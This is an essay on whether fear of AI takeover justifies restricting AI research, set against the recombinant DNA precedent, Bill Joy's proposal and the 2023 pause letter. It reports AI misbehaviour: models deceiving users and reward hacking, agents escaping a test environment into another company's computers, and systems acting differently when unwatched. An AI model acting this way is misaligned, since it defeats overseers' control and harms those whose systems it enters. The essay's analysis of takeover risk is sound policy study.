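# Fear of AI takeover as a reason to restrict or ban AI research, and the case against such limits

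## The argument from AI takeover to legal limits on research

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans now make, against human wishes. It might happen suddenly, through sabotage or force, or slowly, as governments and companies hand over functions to software that they can no longer switch off or replace. Not every disaster involving AI would be a takeover. If a criminal used a chatbot to design a pathogen that killed a great many people, humans would still be in control afterward.

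Most of the concern is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Some researchers, and lately some legislators, want the law to restrict or forbid the research that leads to it. Their opponents think such limits are unwarranted, unenforceable or more harmful than the risk. The two sides often talk past each other because "AI is dangerous" and "the law should stop AI research" are different claims, and it takes a fair amount of argument to get from the first to the second.

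### Why a takeover might be possible

A takeover requires systems that could win a contest with human institutions, and researchers have become much less willing to rule such systems out. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended a safety workshop in October 2026 writes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems repeatedly designing and building better AI systems, which could make progress much faster than when humans do the work. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

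Capability alone would be harmless if developers could choose what their systems aim at. (An "aim" here is a result that a system's behaviour steadily brings about, whether or not the system wants anything.) But engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs score well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can set those weights by hand to give a model a particular goal, or predict with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of superintelligence for many years. Their evidence is that, despite developers'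 efforts to prevent it, current models deceive users and "reward hack", which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. This is good evidence that training leaves gaps between intended and actual aims, known as misalignment, but weaker evidence that the gaps in a future system would be of the kind that leads to a takeover.

A stray aim could lead an AI system to take over because power is useful. Money, computers and freedom from interruption help with almost any aim. A system trained to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives two well-known versions of the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human bodies consist of useful resources and that human survival depends on many more. Sam Altman, now head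 of OpenAI, thought a superintelligence was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile, and would wipe them out while pursuing something else. The argument does not assume a drive to dominate, so the common reply that machines lack one does not address it directly. It does assume that systems pursue aims persistently over long stretches of work. A program that answers one question and stops hardly fits that description, but developers now sell agents that do.

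### From the danger to a law

None of this yet mentions legislation. To get there, the policy argument needs five steps.

1. AI systems capable of a takeover may exist soon.
2. Nobody can reliably control such systems.
3. Humans could not undo a loss of control.
4. Milder measures would not suffice.
5. Governments can enforce a legal limit, and the limit costs less than the harm it prevents.

A person can reject any one of these and accept the other four.

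The argument's claim about timing was once the easiest to reject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in a large 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Anyone who still expects a date like that can accept the rest of the argument and see no hurry. But few of the people closest to the work now give dates that late, and Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Automated research would still need chips and time for experiments, and how quickly it would lead to superintelligence is a guess.

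Some people inside the AI companies have themselves raised doubts about control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic testing whether the company's alignment methods hold up, said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both men are describing the current state of the field, so a critic can agree with them and still expect the methods to improve along with the models, perhaps with the models' help.

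Takeover differs from the other dangers because it would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive and recover from AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but could not recover from systems able to disempower it permanently. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Those who reject this step in the argument usually expect smaller failures to come first. Some participants in a 2026 expert poll, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, thought that warning events would trigger protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the world's population. Whether they are right depends on whether a system capable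 of a takeover would fail visibly before it succeeded, which nobody can settle by experiment.

Scher and colleagues reject milder measures such as licensing, strengthening defenders early, a joint international project, or racing ahead while holding rivals back. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. This objection works better against some of these measures than others. A regulator could refuse a licence until the applicant knows how to align its system, even if the regulator does not, and if no applicant could qualify, licensing would amount to a ban. Other people worried about takeover stop short of prohibition. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan, governments would slow the research, force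 companies to be more open, and spread power among more firms and countries.

The last step in the argument is that limits can be enforced and would do less harm than racing. Advocates think enforcement is possible because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. Enforcement would also have to be worldwide, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Scher and colleagues concede that limits would mean lost benefits, losses to industry and financial markets, and some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur,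 thinks they underestimate one of these harms. When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause at a November 2026 conference, Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

It is tempting to think that the first three steps do all the work, since a danger that is near, uncontrollable and permanent sounds like reason enough. A little arithmetic shows why it is not. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover if governments use only milder measures, and *q* the chance under the proposed limit. Let *L* be the loss from a takeover and *C* the full cost of the limit, including any new dangers it creates. The limit is worth having if

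(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The first three steps establish, at most, that AI is dangerous without a limit and that *L* is enormous. They don't establish *q* or *C*. If nobody can enforce the limit, *q* equals *p*, so the left side is zero however large *L* is. If only careful developers obey the limit, *q* may even exceed *p*. The formula also explains why advocates are willing to accept such heavy burdens. If the loss is the death of eight billion people, a limit that lowers the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Showing that a ban would be burdensome and imperfectly enforced is not enough to rebut this argument.

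### What experts estimate

In the newest expert forecasts, from a Forecasting Research Institute poll run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year span. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In a slow scenario, where AI is merely a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, it was 1% and 10%. The institute's summary omits the number of experts who answered. The poll's definition of catastrophe also fits takeover only loosely, since it would include a war that human commanders fought with AI weapons and exclude a takeover that killed nobody.

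*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities, but for much less severe outcomes. In late 2025, 272 international experts assessed 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. On average, they put the chance that misalignment would cause a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Such an event could fall far short of a takeover, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction. They are more relevant to whether milder measures would be enough. Opponents of legal limits can point out that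 ordinary precautions nearly halve the estimated risk, and supporters that the remaining risk is far above what regulators tolerate elsewhere. The survey did not define the precautions, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

The older 2023 survey asked a more relevant question, the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the 1,321 answers with chatbots' answers to the same question. The median human answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because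 he thought the questions were written from an "existential-risk" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives his complaint some support. It describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, who did not put existential risk first when asked in an open-ended question what worried them. That is compatible with a 5% estimate, since people can think a disaster possible and worry more about something else.

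Risk estimates by named individuals are nearly useless for measuring opinion in the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), but the speakers defined the outcome differently. It gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. Hubinger's more recent estimate at least includes a time frame, with a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade.

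Researchers may support limits on AI development for reasons other than fear of takeover. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems. Some may have been worried about jobs or cyberattacks. Researchers who agree on slowing down may also disagree about when to speed up again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks they see and which remedies look promising, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority.

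Scher and colleagues take 10% as a round figure for expert opinion on the risk and call it unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a nuclear regulator can calculate failure rates from components and past accidents, whereas the AI estimates summarise people's judgement. These estimates justify taking the first three steps of the argument seriously, but they aren't evidence of whether a law would work.

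### The kinds of legal limit

"Restricting AI research" covers laws that have little in common. The table runs roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Limit | What the law would require | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers tell an authority what they are training, how they test it and what goes wrong | Neither products nor inquiry, beyond the paperwork |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to release a system, or to train one | Products if the licence covers release; inquiry if it covers training |
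| Secrecy of results | Researchers may do the work but may not publish certain findings | Inquiry, because others can no longer check or extend it |
| Compute threshold | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation, or may do so only with approval | Inquiry at large scale; small experiments stay free |
| Pause | Work of a stated kind stops until a date or until developers meet a condition | Inquiry, if the pause covers training, for as long as it lasts |
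| Ban on a kind of system | Nobody may build, for instance, a superintelligence | Products on its face; inquiry once "build" includes experiments on the way |
| Ban on a line of research | Nobody may work on named problems, such as more efficient training methods | Inquiry directly |

The order is only rough, since a permanent licensing regime may weigh more heavily than a three-month pause.

Governments have so far mostly restricted access to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the models went offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI then had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access. More such restrictions seem likely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll gave a 50% chance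 that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

However, a limit on release comes too late to address the fear of takeover. A system that nobody can control is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers. People who fear takeover therefore often argue for limits further down the table, where the restrictions shift from products towards research.

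Proposals then usually turn to compute thresholds, because computation is easy to define. It is measured in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public in 2025 and that, by their figures, took about four times as much computation. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a threshold that stops dangerous systems this year may permit them a few years later.

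Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research into the algorithms themselves, and on research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This closes the gap in principle but makes the law much more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but they would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, as the proposal provides, to learn whether someone has found a better training method.

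## Earlier calls to stop research: recombinant DNA and Bill Joy

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, and some of them feared they would create a new disease. Nobody had observed such a danger, but biologists paused part of the work, then resumed it under rules. Both sides of the AI debate cite the episode, though it supports each side's case less than they tend to think.

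### How the biologists stopped and started again

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Researchers usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the spliced DNA got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

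Soon many other laboratories were planning similar experiments. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked colleagues throughout the world to hold off voluntarily on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant work could go on, though they urged caution about splicing animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

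Nobody had the power to enforce the request, yet by most accounts every laboratory complied during the seven-month halt. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work should resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the halt with precautions that became stricter the more dangerous an experiment might be. For the least dangerous experiments, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while for the most dangerous they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits because no existing facility could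 contain them. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that the dissenters in the vote included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant, although they were not law. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to follow them. The NIH could hardly have waited much longer, because the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", as its director at the time, Donald Fredrickson, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

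Cambridge, Massachusetts, then went further. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately dangerous recombinant work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only work at the two highest containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written within weeks by activists who wanted a wider ban, though later accounts often describe a halt to all recombinant research in the city. The council later added four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

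The council acted under its authority over public health, but Science for the People describes a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests that the city relied on the universities to comply. The halt ended after a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard 75 hours of testimony. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board agreed unanimously to allow the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations as a binding ordinance, which also prohibited research requiring the highest level of containment.

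The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would regulate recombinant DNA research in some form. Counts of the bills introduced range from 12 to 16. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes proposals that ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping all recombinant research until the risk had been assessed. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that one bill carried a fine of $50,000 and possible imprisonment. Two of the bills got through committee, but neither came to a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson credits their failure to scientists, who lobbied hard after reading the penalties. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi think the benefits of the research may also have become too obvious to ignore, since bacteria were making human insulin by 1978.

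The evidence had changed too. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain of *E. coli* in most laboratories was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH lowered its containment requirements in a revision that took effect in January 1979, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and no one had demonstrated a hazard. Politics probably helped as well. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes the federal relaxation as part of the Reagan administration's wider deregulation.

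### What the precedent supports

Supporters of limits on AI can point to a seven-month halt that scientists obeyed and that did no visible damage to the field. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues from it that oversight and innovation can coexist. Cambridge is perhaps the better example, because its rules were binding. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, at first tried to avoid cities that regulated recombinant DNA, but Scheffler found that it settled on Cambridge in 1980. It wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and preferred a city with known rules to neighbours that might still ban the work. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The ordinance did not prevent this growth, though the universities surely had more to do with it.

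Opponents reply that the feared disease never appeared, but this is a weak argument by itself. A precaution against a danger that has a one in twenty chance of being real will look needless nineteen times out of twenty, and it may still be worth taking. The slow revision of the rules is better evidence for the opponents. Fredrickson thought that the guidelines needed revision within six months, but the revision took thirty months. Congress would probably have taken even longer to amend a statute. Restrictions also pushed work elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, moved important cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he expected the Cambridge rules to delay him.

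Attempts to stop dangerous research can also block research into the danger. In May 1977, opponents of recombinant DNA research asked a federal court to stop an experiment that the government had planned in order to measure the risk. The court refused in March 1978. A ruling for the opponents would have left the risk uncertain for longer. The researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

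The field only partly governed itself, contrary to the opponents' other claim. Scientists wrote most of the rules, but the NIH controlled their grants and Congress was threatening to step in. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared "crippling restrictions", as quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. Some governments did legislate. Besides Cambridge, Talbot lists five other towns and cities, plus New York State and Maryland. The National Library of Medicine's history wrongly states that no federal, state or local controls became law.

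### How AI is different

Most of the differences make a voluntary halt harder for AI. In 1974 molecular biology was a small field, a few famous people could speak for much of it, and one agency paid for most of the American work. Little money was at stake because the technique, as the Asilomar statement described it, had no practical application yet. Today's leading AI developers depend on selling the systems they train. Even in the 1970s, some biologists worried about the harm delay could do. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale University, who told an earlier meeting that safety precautions would use up grants and delay the control of cancer.

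The hazards of recombinant DNA were also easier to test than those of AI. Researchers could learn about the danger without risking an epidemic by feeding bacteria to mice or counting how many survived outside a laboratory. A test of whether an AI system would take over is less informative, because the system might behave well while humans watch it closely but differently once it has more power. Containment is harder too, because an AI system, unlike a bacterium, can look for ways out. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment in 2026.

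The Asilomar precedent is compatible with some limits on AI. The biologists there let most work proceed because they thought they could contain it, and they deferred the experiments they could not contain. Anyone who believes no laboratory can contain a superintelligence could apply the same rule and defer building one. The rule would not justify stopping AI research in general, and it does not settle whether that belief is correct.

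Limits may be easier to enforce on AI research than on recombinant DNA research, because a laboratory could splice genes with modest equipment, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit seriously dangerous AI if it needs large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If such AI became cheap and widely accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering would be the closer model.

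Expert support for caution has also grown. Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015, noted that recombinant DNA had alarmed leading practitioners, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. That contrast is much weaker now that employees of the leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Other attempts at voluntary restraint

Scientists rarely stop their own work because of what it might lead to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six cases of self-governance that somewhat resemble AI development. Self-governance seems more likely in small fields where the danger is vivid, respected scientists and journals support it, and governments look ready to act if nobody else does.

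The case closest in spirit to Asilomar came from physics. In 1939 Leo Szilard and a few colleagues asked other physicists to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, for fear that Germany would use it to build a bomb. (Szilard had earlier patented the nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as AI Impacts recounts.) Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. American journals began withholding papers the following year, and secrecy laws later replaced voluntary restraint. The physicists continued their own research, however, until it produced the bomb.

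Gene editing is a more recent example. In 2015 a group of scientists that included veterans of Asilomar called on researchers not to make heritable changes to human DNA. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In the United States, Congress had already used a spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such treatments. Spivak and his co-authors think this cut short an ongoing public debate. Congress can evidently restrict a technology quickly when it wants to, though here it restricted treatment and left laboratory research alone.

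Joliot and He each needed only his own laboratory to defeat voluntary restraint. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a takeover, one developer could likewise defeat a voluntary agreement on AI. Those who want restraint therefore have a reason to prefer law, provided that it can reach everyone who might defect.

### Bill Joy's proposal and the replies

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted restraint on a much larger scale. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, partly because engineered organisms and robots might make copies of themselves. He also expected these technologies to be within reach of small groups, since they would require little more than knowledge, while nuclear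 weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He thought computers powerful enough for human-level robots might exist by about 2030.

Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that society would give up technologies that were too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Berg had asked for a temporary halt to particular experiments, but Joy offered no date or test for resuming the work. He proposed enforcing relinquishment through inspections of laboratories and companies, a code of conduct for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and whistleblowers.

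Joy's main precedent was the renunciation of biological weapons, first by the United States alone and then by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). It is a poor precedent for his proposal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The treaty also forbids weapons but leaves biology legal, while Joy wanted to limit what people could find out. And if he was right that dangerous work would need only knowledge, inspectors would have had little to check. Frontier AI has so far depended on large data centres, which makes his proposal more enforceable for AI than he implied.

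Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed with him about much of the danger but thought broad relinquishment was impossible without something like a totalitarian state. He argued that the technologies were advancing through thousands of small and mostly harmless steps, so governments would have to stop nearly all of them, and people would lose cures for diseases as a result. He also expected the work to move underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Kurzweil was willing to give up narrow categories of technology, such as nanomachines that could reproduce in the natural environment. For everything else he favoured faster work on defences, and he pointed out that antivirus software had kept computer viruses tolerable.

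Hodak's warning about a surveillance state is close to Kurzweil's objection, which is still a serious one. The analogy with computer viruses is less convincing for takeover. Antivirus software works because its makers can study a virus and respond, and because the damage is usually repairable. Kurzweil himself conceded in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that no purely technical defence would hold against an intelligence greater than ours. He hoped that open markets and gradual development would give AI humane values, though nobody has shown that markets reliably do this.

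John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different objection in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought Joy had projected the technology's development without considering society's influence on it. Courts, governments, markets, professions and protest movements all change what people do with an invention, and public resistance to genetically modified food was an example. Brown and Duguid also considered nanotechnology and intelligent robots too remote for confident predictions.

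This is a good argument against inevitability, but it doesn't count against legal limits, since campaigning for a law is one way society responds to a technology. It also assumes that society will have time to respond. People could object to modified crops while farmers were still planting them, and governments could change the rules. If AI research sped up sharply once AI systems were doing it, institutions might have only months to act.

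### The answers from AI researchers in 2009 and 2016

Joy was not an AI researcher, and for years most people in the field treated fears like his as science fiction. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider them. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, chosen to echo the biologists' meeting, but reached a much calmer conclusion. Its report, published that August, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and about a large-scale loss of control. The members proposed no halt, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to limit surprises.

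Horvitz also helped found the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* at Stanford University, which appoints a new panel every few years. The first panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, reported in 2016 that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon. It also called attempts to regulate AI as a whole misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between, say, cars and hospitals. It warned that badly informed rules might stifle innovation or drive it to other countries, and urged governments to acquire the technical expertise to regulate particular uses well.

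After later events, a loss of control can no longer be dismissed as remote. In 2026 AI agents working on long tasks broke into other organisations' computers. Today's agents mostly get their tasks from people, so they may still not be "self-sustaining" in the panel's sense, but the argument that AI could take over never depended on a system inventing its own goals.

The 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion has also lost much of its force. The panel could treat the idea mainly as a concern of futurists and novelists, but employees of the leading AI companies now share that concern. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, however, and the panel may yet turn out to be right.

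The 2016 panel's objection to a general law has held up better, though not completely. In 2016 a system that drove a car had little in common with one that read X-rays, so it made sense to leave each to its own regulator. A single model can now write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and a regulator for one industry can't easily deal with dangers that arise in training. Legislators can also avoid defining AI by regulating training runs above a compute threshold. But a law against superintelligence would be harder to define, because legislators would have to describe a system that nobody has yet built.

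People worry as much as ever that restrictions will drive research abroad. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, a national law alone would gain about as much time as the biologists' 1974 halt did.

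## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The request was roughly for what the biologists had done in 1974. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not arrange the pause quickly.

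The request was fairly narrow, since developers could still sell existing systems and do most kinds of research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold, because most researchers considered computation a good proxy for a system's power.

Fear of takeover was only one of the signatories' reasons. They described a race to build systems that not even the builders could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether anyone should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions. They also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent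 review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". No developer could have met that standard in 2023 or could meet it today. Read literally, the standard would have made the six-month pause indefinite, but the letter included no test for when training could resume.

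By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, whom the institute had consulted on the text. The physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk also signed. The institute cited Asilomar as a precedent, but some of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were giving up their own experiments, while most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executive of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

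No pause followed, either voluntary or imposed by governments. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so even full compliance might have changed little at the company the signatories worried about most.

### Would progress return in one jump?

Some of the most careful criticism came from people who took the danger seriously. In an online forum debate later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her best-known argument concerns an "overhang", AI researchers' term for capability that developers could reach with existing chips and methods but have not yet used.

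A pause on training would not stop chipmakers from improving their chips or researchers from finding better training methods by experimenting with small models. When the pause ended, developers would apply all of these gains at once, and the next model would be much stronger than the last. Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from jumps like this. When progress is gradual, people can find a fault in one model and correct it before the next, and they can use well-tested older models to help check a new one. After a big jump, they have less time to correct faults, and the older models may be too weak to help.

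The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. Belrose assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 30 months, so it would grow by a factor of 16 during a ten-year pause. During the six-month pause the letter asked for, it would grow by a factor of 2<sup>6/30</sup>, or about 1.15, and a 15% improvement is hardly a dangerous jump.

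AI models improve not only because of better hardware, but also because developers spend more each year and find better methods. A broader measure of progress is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that this length has been doubling about every four months and that the company's Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. If all the progress behind this trend continued during a six-month pause, the first model afterwards would manage tasks of 12 × 2<sup>6/4</sup>, or about 34 hours. Without the pause, developers would have reached 34 hours at the same time, but they could have studied a 24-hour model on the way. After a two-year pause, the first model would manage tasks 64 times as long as the last model before it, and developers would have had no models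 in between to study.

These figures are upper limits. Developers learn a good deal from training large models, which they could not do during a pause. They would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, and that would slow hardware progress. At the rate Belrose assumed, hardware improvements alone would bring a factor of 1.7 over two years instead of 64. The strength of the overhang argument depends heavily on where the true figure falls between those two.

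Regulators could also soften the jump by raising a compute limit in steps. Belrose accepted that a gradual end would help, but she doubted that governments would manage one. She expected a political fight over when to resume, with pressure to lift the limit quickly as countries outside the pause caught up.

Nobody has paused AI training long enough to find out how much progress would accumulate during a pause. The closest test came in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company halted some aspects of training, but two weeks is far too short to reveal an overhang.

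Belrose assumed that progress would be gradual if governments left it alone, partly because each further gain in capability takes disproportionately more computation. Progress has since sped up. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles faster. The company also considers recursive self-improvement possible, though not inevitable. If it happened, capability could jump even without a pause, which would give people who fear jumps a reason to stop beforehand. This weakens Belrose's argument but doesn't refute it, because faster progress in methods would also make the overhang from a pause larger.

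### Does safety research need the newest models?

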